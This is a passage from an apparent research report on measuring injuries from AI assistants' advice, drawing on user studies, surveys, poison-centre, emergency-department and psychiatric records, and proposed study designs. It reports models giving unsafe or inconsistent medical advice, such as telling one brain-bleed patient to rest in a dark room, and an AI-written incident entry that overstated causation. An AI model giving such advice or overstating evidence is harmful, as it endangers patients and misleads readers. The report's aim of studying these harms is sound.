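Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much useful information gets lost between a model and its user. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course for each scenario, and four others had drawn up the lists of relevant conditions.

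The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

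| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the loss occurred because participants left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the brain bleed in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

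Participants also left out relevant conditions that the model had suggested. Only about half of those who saw a relevant condition in the conversation listed one, even assuming that everyone who listed one got it from the model. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they would have done nearly as well by choosing at random from the model's suggestions. If people treat unsafe advice the same way, they will often not follow it, but rarely because they noticed the danger.

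Nobody in the trial was ill, and participants earned £2.25 and lost nothing by choosing badly. Real patients have more reason to read the answer carefully, and can describe their own pain instead of picking details out of a written case. But they may also be frightened, feverish or embarrassed. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios leave out urgency and stress, so the gap between models and users could be larger or smaller in real life. They collected the data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now long out of date. A newer assistant that asks better questions might recover many of the missing facts, but a higher score alone wouldn't show this.

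When the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the human participants did. GPT-4o's results in each scenario didn't predict the participants' results for naming conditions, and only weakly predicted them for the course of action. This is a good reason to have people rather than an AI model play the user in the electrical test.

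### Visits that people skip

The largest figures on what people do after asking an assistant come from surveys about seeing a doctor. The polling company Gallup and the nonprofit West Health surveyed 5,660 US adults between October 27 and December 22, 2025. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 14% of those who had used AI for health advice in the past 30 days said it had led them to skip a visit in that time. They project this to about 14 million people. That projection is hard to reconcile with West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), which estimates that just over 66 million adults have ever used AI for health advice. Even 14% of that whole group is about 9 million.

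KFF (2026), a US health research organisation, asked a broader question in its poll of February and March 2026. Of the people who had used AI for physical-health advice in the past year, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, which leaves 42% who didn't. The margin of error is 6 percentage points, because only 407 people in the poll had used AI this way. One poll can't show a trend, although TechTarget called the 42% "a startling new trend". KFF also didn't ask whether these people needed a doctor or had already seen one. In the Gallup survey, 56% of recent users said they had used AI for research after a visit.

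A skipped visit injures someone only if they have a condition that the doctor would have found and the delay makes it worse. Many visits would have changed nothing. An assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week told PBS that she doesn't necessarily have time for something that feels minor, and if it is minor, skipping the visit does her no harm. If 1 in 1,000 of the 14 million people had such a condition, and the delay harmged one in ten of those, there would be 1,400 injuries a month. If only 1 in 100,000 had one, there would be 14. The surveys can't show which figure is closer. Some skipped visits also spare people a risky test or treatment. In the Gallup survey, 19% said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures.

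The opposite problem is that people don't seek care when an assistant tells them to. In *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) analysed 116,890 completed sessions on a public symptom-checking site run by their employer, Infermedica. Users could fill in a questionnaire or talk to a chatbot, and the same medical software chose the recommendation either way. The site then asked users what they intended to do.

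| Recommendation | Intended to follow it, questionnaire | Intended to follow it, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 61.9% | 85.4% |
| Go to an emergency department | 10.5% | 23.7% |
| Call an ambulance | 4.9% | 11.5% |

People were most willing to follow the advice that required the least effort. They are therefore especially likely to follow under-triaged advice, because many of them would prefer to do what it recommends. But this preference also limits how much difference the error makes. If only 24 of 100 people with an emergency would go to hospital when told to, wrong advice can keep at most 24 of them away. An estimate that treated all 100 as diverted from hospital would be at least four times too high. The true share who go may be higher than the table suggests, because someone phoning an ambulance is unlikely to stop and answer a survey.

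### Whether people notice unsafe advice

*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that patients don't notice dangerous advice. In August 2023, the researchers put 100 questions from a German patient forum to ChatGPT-4. Three specialists in the relevant field checked each answer, and at least one specialist flagged each of 16 answers as potentially harmful. The 64 patients in the study rated those 16 no lower for usefulness or empathy than the rest. The specialists rated them lower for usefulness, at 3.93 out of 5 compared with 4.59 for the rest.

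Spotting the danger could take specialist knowledge, such as knowing that gallstones larger than 3 centimetres carry a higher risk of cancer. But in 15 of the 16 cases only one of the three specialists saw any danger, and nobody asked the patients whether they thought the advice was safe. A patient could find an answer useful and still check it before acting.

In a more direct test, Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 invented chatbot replies about five health problems and asked whether each was accurate. Across the five inaccurate replies, people recognised the error 58% of the time, accepted the advice as accurate 23% of the time, and were neutral the rest of the time. They also rejected accurate advice 14% of the time. People most often accepted the inaccurate replies about a headache with disturbed vision (36%) and chest pain (27%), both of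 which can be emergencies. Only 11% accepted the inaccurate reply about heartburn.

People using an assistant at home may notice fewer mistakes than the participants did. Participants could compare three replies to each problem, and the question about accuracy prompted them to look for mistakes. But they had no illness of their own to compare with the advice. Denecke and Gabarron also decided which replies were accurate without asking a clinician to check.

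Experts also miss errors in AI advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions first alone and then with a model's help. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. That figure was 92% when the model's advice had no supporting citation and 35% when it had one. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people adopted an AI's moral advice less often when it came with bad justifications. Both results suggest that people judge advice partly by the support given for it, so a wrong dose may be more dangerous with a citation than without one.

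Warnings may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been told about AI errors said they had noticed some during a sorting task, compared with 81.6% of the others. But Denecke and Gabarron found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. Readers also can't tell which answer is wrong from a standard line at the end of every answer.

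People's reports about their own judgement are unreliable. In a May 2026 poll by KFF (2026), 69% of those who used AI for health information at least monthly were confident they could tell whether it was true. In the Gallup survey, 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. This figure includes false alarms and omits every danger that users missed, so it doesn't measure how common unsafe answers are. The missed dangers matter most for injuries, since people are less likely to act on advice they think is unsafe.

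### Ways to measure follow-through

Much of this evidence concerns what people think or intend rather than what they do. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found the same weakness in experiments on whether people would follow a chatbot's medical advice.

A company can look for actions in later messages from the same conversation. A parent who writes "she's had 10 ml, when can I give more?" shows what they did without having to recall it weeks later. But most people never report back, and those who do are unusual. In an invented example, 1,000 people get an unsafe answer, 100 act on it and ten of those come to harm. Half of the injured mention it to the assistant, as do 10% of those who acted without harm. Of the 900 who didn't act, 2% say so. The logs then contain 32 reports, of which 14 (44%) are from people who acted, although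 only 10% of all the people who got the answer did. Of those 14 people, five (36%) came to harm, compared with 10% of everyone who acted. The worst injuries may be missing from the logs because someone who is unconscious can't send a message.

Follow-up surveys can reach people who don't return. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The rate was 73.0% for conversations about health. People were no less likely to follow high-stakes advice, and they followed surprising advice more often.

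These figures probably overstate how often people carry out any particular instruction. A conversation can contain many suggestions, and someone who followed only one could honestly answer yes. Luettgau and colleagues also warn that participants may have misremembered or given the answer that looked best. The study can't show what people do with dangerous advice, because a filter replaced harmful replies before participants saw them. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply.

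About 95% of those participants came back for the second survey, but ordinary users are much harder to survey. In the study by Marecka and colleagues, 31.2% of chatbot users and 5.9% of questionnaire users answered the question about their intentions. Among the chatbot users who answered, 34.3% intended to follow the recommendation. The share among all chatbot users could therefore be anywhere from 11%, if none of the others intended to follow it, to 79%, if all of them did.

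Diaries rely less on memory because they ask people every day or every few days what they did. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used a similar design, in which people held 12 conversations over three weeks and regularly reported what they had done with the advice. Frequent questions can change behaviour, though, since a person who expects to report on a repair may take more care over it. People who tire of the diary also drop out, and they may be less careful than those who stay. The 2026 study had 1,400 participants in four groups, one of which didn't use AI, so it covered at most about 12,600 AI conversations. If 1 in 10,000 contained an unsafe answer, the diaries would include about one.

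Trials with real patients can use appointment and pharmacy records to check what people do. But their safeguards, such as the supervising physician in the AMIE trial, bias the results. No ethical trial would let a patient act on advice the researchers knew to be dangerous. A company that finds an unsafe answer in its logs has a similar problem, because it should warn the user, and the warning changes what the user does next.

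Researchers therefore have to combine evidence on how often people follow safe advice with evidence on how often they notice errors. If 73% of people follow health advice, and they fail to reject wrong advice 42% of the time, as in Denecke and Gabarron's survey, about 31% would act on an unsafe answer. This estimate is crude because it combines figures from two very different groups. It is probably too high for a strange dose, which may not match the label, and could be too low for an answer that wrongly tells people to stay at home.

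A safer experiment could measure the dose directly. Researchers would give parents an invented case and an assistant's answer, which for some parents would contain a planted error, and ask them to measure out the medicine at home. The bottle would have its normal label but contain coloured water, and no child would take part. The researchers could count how many parents filled the syringe to the wrong line. Parents who know someone will check the syringe may read the label more carefully than they would when giving a sick child medicine at night, so the count would probably be too low.

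## Tracing injuries in hospital, poison-centre and rescue records

A parent who measures out the wrong dose of a child's medicine may phone a poison centre or take the child to hospital, and both keep records. Researchers can therefore also start with people who were injured and find out whose advice they had followed. The main obstacle is that the staff who write the records seldom ask patients or callers about advice they followed.

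### Case reports and incident databases

A case report, such as the one on the man with bromism, shows that a kind of injury can happen. It can't be used to estimate how often, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unpublished or how many people followed the same advice unharmed. Doctors also write up the cases that surprise them, such as bromism, which is now rare. A fall from a ladder after bad advice looks like any other fall from a ladder, so it is less likely to be published.

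Reiter describes two public collections of incidents. HumanLine publishes stories that people send in or that the media have covered. The AI Incident Database is much larger but, in Reiter's view, less carefully edited. Most people haven't heard of either, so coverage is very uneven. Five entries in a year could come from 500 injuries if 1 in 100 is reported, or from 50,000 if 1 in 10,000 is. If the number rises to ten, the increase may only reflect greater interest among journalists.

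Entries don't correspond one-to-one with injured people either. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) is one entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, but it covers a Danish study that found 38 patients with possible harm. An AI wrote in the entry that chatbot use "directly led to" worse mental health, although the Danish researchers had warned that their findings were not evidence of causation.

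Britain and many other countries legally require reports of harmful incidents involving medicines, medical devices and other consumer products. Reiter knew of no comparable requirement for chatbots as of April 2026. The closest is the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. But a company can report only the injuries it hears about, and someone who gets an electric shock after following ChatGPT's advice has little reason to tell OpenAI. Reiter suggests that governments also make it easy for users to report problems. User reports would reveal more cases, but they would not show how often the advice leads to injury.

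### What emergency departments write down

The National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) is the main US source on injuries from everyday products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, runs it with a sample of hospitals. CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions* explains how a case gets in:

1. Emergency staff ask the patient how the injury happened and write the answer in the medical record.
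2. A coder at the hospital reads the day's emergency records and picks out injuries that involve a consumer product or a recreational activity.
3. The coder enters the patient's age and sex, the diagnosis, the body part, the products and the place, and adds a description of up to 400 characters.
4. CPSC checks the entry and weights it to stand for similar hospitals across the country.
5. Investigators interview a small number of patients or their relatives.

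CPSC's *NEISS Coding Manual* (2020) lists every field, and none is for the source of advice. The description is supposed to include the "why" and "how", so it could mention a chatbot, but only if the patient brought it up and the staff wrote it down. One of the manual's sample descriptions is of an 80-year-old woman who caught her foot on an extension cord while vacuuming, and it includes the 11-centimetre cut on her scalp. A description of someone who miswired a socket would probably include as much detail about the burn but omit where the instructions came from.

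NEISS also excludes many of the injuries that bad advice could cause.

| Reason for the emergency visit | Does NEISS include it? |
|---|---|
| Cut from a power saw, or a fall while hiking | Yes |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning at home | Yes |
| Poisoning by a medicine, child under 5 | Yes |
| Poisoning by a medicine, age 5 or over | No |
| Illness from badly preserved food | No |
| Illness from a plant | Only if it began with a product or an activity such as hiking |
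| Illness that got worse because the patient waited | No |

The last row matters most for medical advice. If an assistant tells a man with a heart attack to rest until morning, the hospital records only the heart attack. No injury code exists for the delay, so under-triage hardly shows up in injury statistics.

Until 2025, some NEISS hospitals recorded every kind of injury for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), including harm from medicines in adults. Carrier Management (2025) reported that CDC staff cuts would end this work, and Griffin (2026), in *Modernization or Misstep?*, describes an abrupt shutdown. CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information* had projected 82,000 cases of adverse drug effects for 2025.

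CPSC designed the current NEISS sample for 100 hospitals, but 77 were taking part at the start of 2025. By July 2026 roughly 70 remained, with none in 14 states, according to CPSC (2026). The agency plans to have a replacement, NEISS-R, fully running by early 2027. A contractor will take electronic records from 100 hospitals across all 50 states and filter them by injury code. *CPSC's NEISS Overhaul*, from the law firm Burr & Forman, puts the expected increase at about 400,000 to 2 million records a year. Some hospitals may not join, because the agency now says participation is voluntary, after hospitals were told in a presentation that it was required, according to Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026).

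More records would help measure rare injuries. But the new system no longer uses coders to read the notes, and any mention of a chatbot will be lost if the contractor passes on codes without a description.

National estimates also vary widely when they are based on only a few cases. CPSC drew its sample from a list with 2,984 small hospitals, of which 31 were reporting in 2024, so each case at one of those 31 counts as about 96 nationally, before an adjustment for how busy the hospitals are. A case at a children's hospital counts as about eight. Three case descriptions that mention a chatbot could therefore produce a national estimate of nearly 300 injuries if the patients all went to small hospitals, or about 24 if they all went to children's hospitals.

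The follow-up interviews are the easiest place to add a question about advice. CPSC picks about 7,000 hospital cases a year for investigation and completes 750. If it asked all 750 people and none had used an assistant, the true share could still be as high as 0.4%, by the rule of three. That would be about 1,260 of the estimated 315,480 injuries from home workshop equipment in 2023. This limit is unreliable because CPSC chooses cases involving products that interest it, and most of the people it picks never complete an interview.

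### Poison centres and the GLP-1 calls

The National Poison Data System covers much of what NEISS leaves out. When someone phones one of the 53 US poison centres, a specialist asks about the substance and the person, gives advice and fills in a record. Hospitals and other healthcare facilities phone too, and accounted for 24% of cases in 2024, according to America's Poison Centers (2026), the centres' national association. The centres' computers upload the records automatically, at a median interval of under five minutes according to the *2022 Annual Report of the National Poison Data System® (NPDS)* (Gummin, Mowry and colleagues, 2023).

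The headings of their report cover the substance, the reason for the exposure, the scenario, the route into the body, the symptoms, the treatment and the outcome. There is no heading for the source of advice, although a specialist may note it. America's Poison Centers' *Non-Member Data Request Form* requires anyone publishing the data to state its other limits. The records rely on what callers report and don't include every exposure in the country, and an exposure isn't necessarily a poisoning. America's Poison Centers' *national impact study* reports that the centres also have financial problems.

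This system can still detect a new danger quickly if the danger has its own code. GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, which treat diabetes and obesity, are an example. HealthDay's *GLP-1 Weight-Loss Boom Linked To Surge In Poison Control Calls* (2026) reports that the centres recorded about 1,000 to 1,500 cases a year involving these drugs before mid-2021, when semaglutide won approval for weight loss, and more than 8,000 in 2023. Most were dosing mistakes, such as injecting the drug daily instead of weekly or starting on the full dose.

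Anyone watching only the total would have missed this increase. The extra 6,500 or so cases were 0.3% of the 2.09 million human exposures in 2024, and the total changed by 0.8% between 2021 and 2022. The increase stood out because specialists record the drug. If an assistant's mistakes caused the same number of extra poisonings, they would be spread over painkillers, cleaning products, mushrooms and hundreds of other substances, and each count might rise too little for anyone to notice. Some of the GLP-1 patients may have taken a dose suggested by a chatbot, but the codes can't show whether they did.

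Assistants could also lower the number of calls without preventing any poisonings. In Lassen News' *Asking AI 'Is this dangerous?' can carry real risks*, the California Poison Control System warns that people are asking chatbots questions they should ask its hotline. If a chatbot wrongly tells a parent that a houseplant is harmless, the centre may never hear about the child. Calls from the public would then fall, while hospitals would keep calling about serious cases. But the same pattern would appear if chatbots were correctly reassuring people about trivial cases.

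Requests for information, as opposed to reports of an exposure, fell by 21% between 2022 and 2024. Some people may have asked chatbots instead. However, requests had already fallen by 48% in 2022, largely because fewer people were asking about COVID vaccines. The centres' own online services also make the figures harder to interpret. National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024* gives a rate of about six exposures per 1,000 people, which excludes cases people entered in its web tool.

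### Searching medical notes in Denmark

Reiter thinks healthcare providers' records are probably the best source of representative data, and points to a study by Olsen and colleagues (2026) in Denmark. The study is about psychiatric harm, but researchers could look for physical injuries in the same way.

Olsen and colleagues searched the notes of every patient who had at least one contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 1, 2022 and June 12, 2025. There were 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients. The search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten other spellings of each, such as "chatbox" and "ChatGBT". The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently, discussed the cases they disagreed on, and concluded that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot. The most common problems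 were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Aarhus University's *New research* lists the same problems.

Thirty-eight out of 53,974 is 0.07%. Reiter gives the number of people as 1.5 million, which is close to the region's whole population. Dividing by that figure instead would make the rate look about 28 times lower.

Olsen and colleagues stress that the 0.07% isn't the true rate of harm either. Staff did not systematically ask patients about chatbots, and only 0.23% of patients had a note that matched the search. If 10% of patients used chatbots, only about one user in 43 would have a matching note. Nobody knows how the 38 would have fared without a chatbot, and in the notes on 32 patients, the chatbot use seemed constructive.

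A version for physical injuries would need notes from emergency departments, hospital wards and family doctors, since few people see a psychiatrist about a physical injury. It would also need more search terms, because people now use Gemini, Claude, Copilot and others. Some terms could match unrelated notes, because Claude is also a first name and "AI" can mean aortic insufficiency, a leaking heart valve. Many doctors also now use AI to write their notes, and a standard line disclosing this could match thousands of records unrelated to AI advice.

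The readers would have a harder job than the Danish pair, because they would have to work out what the assistant had advised, whether the patient did it, and whether the conversation came before the injury or was about how to treat it. Notes will rarely include all this, so the readers would need the patient's permission to read the chat. They should also read some notes that match no search term, just as graders have to read unflagged answers. A sample of a few thousand would probably contain nothing relevant, since only about 1 note in 59,000 matched in Denmark.

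Privacy rules would limit what researchers could publish. Olsen and colleagues were not allowed to describe individual cases or to give exact numbers for any category with fewer than five patients. Injuries from advice take so many forms that most categories would be that small.

### Why flat rescue totals settle little

Rescue teams have years of totals, and hikers have taken up AI quickly. Peterson reports that the share of visitors to Wyoming's Grand Teton National Park who say they use AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year. The team at Mount Shasta, which averages a dozen rescues a year, was still heading for an ordinary 2026. Wyoming had 312 search-and-rescue calls by late October, when Peterson wrote, compared with 466 in 2025 and 377 in 2024. If AI advice were very dangerous, these numbers might have risen sharply.

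The Wyoming comparison is between about ten months of 2026 and full earlier years. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 385 calls, fewer than in 2025 but slightly more than in 2024. "Travel information" includes hotels and opening hours, so the share of visitors who asked about a route may be far below 26%.

Suppose all the same that 26% of the people who might need rescuing use AI, and that it makes each of them 20% more likely to need it. The total then rises by 0.26 × 20%, or 5.2%. That means less than one extra rescue a year at Mount Shasta and about 24 extra calls in Wyoming. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise between two years, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the rise has to be at least

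*2.8 × √(calls in the first year + calls in the second year)*

| | Calls in an ordinary year | Smallest rise likely to be detected | Increase in each AI user's risk that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | 466 | 90 (19%) | 74% |
| Mount Shasta | 12 | 12 (100%) | 385% |

The formula is unreliable for numbers as small as Mount Shasta's, so the table uses exact probabilities there and treats the average of 12 as known. Both rows are optimistic because they assume that the totals vary only by chance. Wyoming's calls rose by 24% between 2024 and 2025, which is more than chance alone would readily explain. Changes in snow or visitor numbers could easily cause a rise of that size.

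The flat totals are evidence against the idea that AI has made hikers several times more likely to need rescue, but they can't rule out a 20% increase or decrease. They would also stay flat if AI got some hikers into trouble and kept as many others out of it. Excess rescues would then be zero, even though AI had led to some of the rescues. The totals also count rescues rather than injuries.

National injury figures have the same weakness. CPSC's estimate for workshop equipment has a standard error of 7%. If the errors in two successive years were independent, the number of injuries would have to change by about 28%, or 87,000, for the change to be likely to be detected. The real threshold is somewhat lower because mostly the same hospitals report each year, but a few hundred injuries from bad advice would still be too few to detect.

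### Asking every patient

The simplest improvement would be a standard question at intake:

1. Staff ask each injured patient whether they looked anything up or asked anyone before it happened. The form lists several sources, such as a search engine, an AI assistant, a video, a relative, a professional and the instructions on the packet.
2. Patients who name an assistant say which one, what it advised and whether they did it.
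3. They can choose to share the conversation.
4. A panel grades the conversation without knowing how badly the patient was hurt.

Psychiatrists have also begun to propose asking patients about their use of AI. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* recommends asking which models they use, for what purpose and how often. For an injury, what the assistant said that day matters more than how often the patient uses it. The conversation itself is worth requesting because some patients mention a chatbot but not what they told it, as *The Parallel Consultation* notes.

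In an invented example, staff ask 20,000 injured patients whether they had consulted an assistant. Of these, 300 had, 60 had followed its advice, and the panel finds that the advice was unsafe in 12 cases, or 0.06% of the injuries (95% interval about 0.03% to 0.10%). A hospital can multiply this share by the number of injuries it treats to estimate its own cases, which it couldn't do with a collection of news stories. The share still includes people who would have been hurt anyway.

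Some patients will be too embarrassed to admit they trusted a chatbot, and others will be glad to have something to blame. Unconscious patients can't answer, and staff are most likely to skip the question on the busiest nights. To catch under-triage, staff would also have to ask patients with serious illnesses whether anyone or anything had advised them to wait. Patients need to know that their answers may become part of a medical record, which a court or insurer could later request.

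A hospital could start collecting this information immediately. Burr & Forman point out that a US federal agency must first give public notice and invite comments if it wants to collect information from ten or more people. The CDC has an approval procedure for gathering extra data with poison centres, but it is meant for public health emergencies.

### Comparing injured people with others

An intake question can show that 30% of people who hurt themselves doing electrical work had asked an assistant first. That figure means little until someone finds out how many of the people who did the same work safely had asked one too. A *case-control study* makes this comparison:

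1. Researchers recruit people with a particular injury (the cases).
2. They find people who did the same kind of job at about the same time without getting hurt (the controls), for example through hardware shops.
3. They ask both groups the same questions about where they got advice.
4. They divide the odds of having used an assistant among the cases by the odds among the controls. The result is the *odds ratio*, which is 1 if there is no link.

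If 150 of 500 cases and 125 of 500 controls had asked an assistant, the odds ratio is (150 × 375) / (350 × 125), or 1.29, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 1.70. Taken at face value, this ratio would mean that about 7% of the injuries would not have happened without the assistant. But the interval includes 1, so the data are also consistent with no effect.

The next table shows how many people such a study needs if a third of the controls have asked an assistant. *Patient use of AI chatbots* (Hutnyan, 2026) reports that about a third of US adults asked an assistant about their physical health in the past year.

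| Odds ratio to detect | Cases needed | Controls needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 140 | 140 |
| 1.5 | 410 | 410 |
| 1.1 | 7,700 | 7,700 |

Bias is a bigger problem than the study's size. Beginners probably ask for advice more than experienced people do, and they also have more accidents, so an assistant could look dangerous because of who uses it. Researchers can match the groups on experience, but only roughly. The distortion is greater in medicine, because people often consult an assistant when their symptoms are already alarming. Injured people may also try harder to remember what they did than controls who weren't hurt. The study also leaves out people whom the assistant persuaded to hire an electrician instead of doing the job themselves, so it misses some of the injuries that advice prevents. Privacy is a smaller problem, because everyone can consent to an interview, though the hospital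 has to make the first contact with the cases.

A *case-crossover study* uses each injured person as their own control to account for differences between people. Researchers check whether the person used an assistant in the 24 hours before the injury and on a comparison day, say a week earlier. Only people who used it on exactly one of the two days affect the result. If 60 people used it only on the day before the injury and 40 only on the comparison day, the odds ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.0 to 2.2.

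This design cancels out experience and general carelessness, because they hardly change in a week. But the job does change. People ask about ladders on the day they climb one, so the study would find a link between asking and injury even if every answer were perfect. A fairer comparison would be another day on which the same person climbed a ladder, but many people won't have climbed one recently enough to remember. The design also suits only injuries that follow quickly, so it would miss bromism, which took three months to develop, or a fire started by a loose wire the next winter. Few people can remember whether they used an assistant on a particular day, so the researchers would want the times from the chat log, and participants would have to consent to that greater intrusion.

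### Joining chat logs to health records

Linkage, which joins records of assistant use to records of injury for the same people, would come closest to observing the whole chain from question to injury:

1. Volunteers agree to donate their chat histories and to let researchers see their health records for the same period.
2. An independent body replaces each name with a code and keeps the key.
3. One team grades the answers without seeing the health records, and a second team identifies injuries without seeing the chats.
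4. The independent body joins the two sets, and researchers compare people who got unsafe answers with people who asked similar questions and got safe ones.

Comparing people with similar questions avoids much of the problem with beginners, but it requires many volunteers. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donated histories, people who asked about health had about 21 health conversations each, so 100,000 such people would supply 2.1 million. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of those conversations contains an unsafe answer, one person in ten acts on it and one in ten of those is injured. The study would then include 210 unsafe answers and about two injuries. With a million volunteers there would be about 21 injuries, enough for a rough estimate if the graders can find nearly all the unsafe answers.

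People who agree to all this may be unusually careful or fond of AI. Their logs will have gaps, because they can delete conversations, switch between assistants or use someone else's phone. Health records also have gaps, because people treat some injuries at home, such as a burn cooled under the kitchen tap.

Chat histories also contain private information about other people. A volunteer who asked about a sister's pregnancy, for example, can consent to share their own conversations but cannot consent on the sister's behalf. NEISS is little use for linking patients to their chat histories, because CPSC gets patients' names and addresses only for the fewer than 1% of cases it follows up. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, permits hospitals to give records to public health authorities without the patient's consent, but does not require them to. A university or an AI company would normally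 need each patient's written permission.

The dispute over NEISS-R shows how people might react to anything less. KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records* reported that a CPSC official had insisted on names, addresses and diagnoses for all emergency patients. In a letter dated September 3, Senator Markey's office (2026) called on the agency to suspend the plan immediately. CPSC says its contractor will store contact details separately for up to six months, for the rare cases it wants to investigate in depth. In principle, investigators could use that time to ask injured people whether they would share a conversation with an AI assistant, though many would probably refuse after this dispute.

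### Outages and new models

When an assistant goes down for a few hours, millions of people lose access at a moment they didn't choose. Researchers could compare injuries during the outage with injuries at the same hours in other weeks. They would need only totals, not names or chats, so this is the least intrusive design.

Comparing injury counts during an outage with those at other times is also nearly hopeless for ordinary injuries. NEISS hospitals report about 450,000 product-related cases a year, or 51 an hour. A ten-hour outage covers about 514 cases, so a study would be likely to detect only a change of more than 12%. If an assistant's advice lies behind 1 injury in 1,000, the outage would prevent about half a case. Detecting an effect that small would take about 7.8 million cases, or more than 17 years of continuous outage. Many users would also switch to another assistant or a search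 engine, and some injuries from advice given before the outage would happen during it.

New models stay in use for longer than outages last, so they provide more data. A company could release a new version in some randomly chosen regions a few months before the others and compare injuries between them. This would be better than comparing injuries before and after a release, because injuries also change with the season. For example, the number of people on ladders changes between November and January regardless of the assistant's advice. The effect would still be small. If advice caused 1 in 1,000 injuries and the new version prevented 71% of those, borrowing OpenAI's figure for factual problems, total injuries would fall by 0.07%. The company would also have to accept giving some regions the worse model for longer.

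Totals are more useful when the injury rarely happens otherwise. If poison centres normally recorded ten adult bromide poisonings a year, about a dozen extra would probably be noticeable. A company could search its graded traffic for strange recommendations of this kind and send the centres a list of the substances with monthly counts. The centres could then look for matching calls without either side sharing names. This would work for bromide or an odd mixture of cleaning products, but not for ten times the right dose of paracetamol, because the centres already get so many calls about painkillers.

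## Comparing the assistant with the advice people would otherwise get

Whether an assistant has made people less safe depends on the advice they would otherwise have gotten, so even a complete count of people hurt after following its advice isn't enough to tell. If 4% of an assistant's answers are unsafe, using it raises the risk of unsafe advice for someone who would otherwise have seen a doctor whose advice is unsafe 1% of the time, but lowers it for someone who would have asked a cousin whose advice is unsafe 10% of the time.

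### What the assistant replaces

A parent whose child has a fever could see a professional, call an advice line, search the web, consult a forum or video, ask a friend, or do nothing. The risk of doing nothing depends on the situation. It was severe in 37% of the NOHARM cases, but it is close to zero for someone who considers replacing a working electrical socket and leaves it alone.

The next table uses invented figures for two groups of parents. The first group asks during the day in a town with clinics and a nurse line, and the second asks at night in a place with neither. For "nothing", the unsafe share is the share of children for whom waiting would be dangerous.

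| Source the parent would have used | Unsafe | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 1% | 50% | 5% |
| Telephone line | 3% | 30% | 5% |
| Search engine | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| Forum or video | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Friend or relative | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| Nothing | 8% | 5% | 30% |
| **Average for the group** | | **2.8%** | **6.6%** |

Suppose each group contains 100,000 parents, 4% of the assistant's answers are unsafe, and 1 in 100 unsafe answers leads to an injury, whether the answer comes from the assistant or another source. If everyone switches to the assistant, injuries rise by 12 in the first group and fall by 26 in the second. The assistant reduces injuries overall if fewer than about 68% of its users resemble the first group.

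It is hard to find out what people would have done without the assistant. A company could ask a random sample of users, but some would say they would have called the doctor because that sounds more responsible than doing nothing. Outages offer a better test, because researchers could see whether calls to nurse lines and searches about fevers rise while an assistant is down. Outages are too short, though, to show a change in injuries.

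Many people use the assistant alongside another source. For someone who asks it about a prescription after seeing a doctor, the baseline is the doctor's advice alone, and the assistant can cause an injury only by changing what the person does with that advice. Search engines also complicate the comparison, because many now show an AI-written answer above the links.

### Two comparisons with doctors, and opposite results

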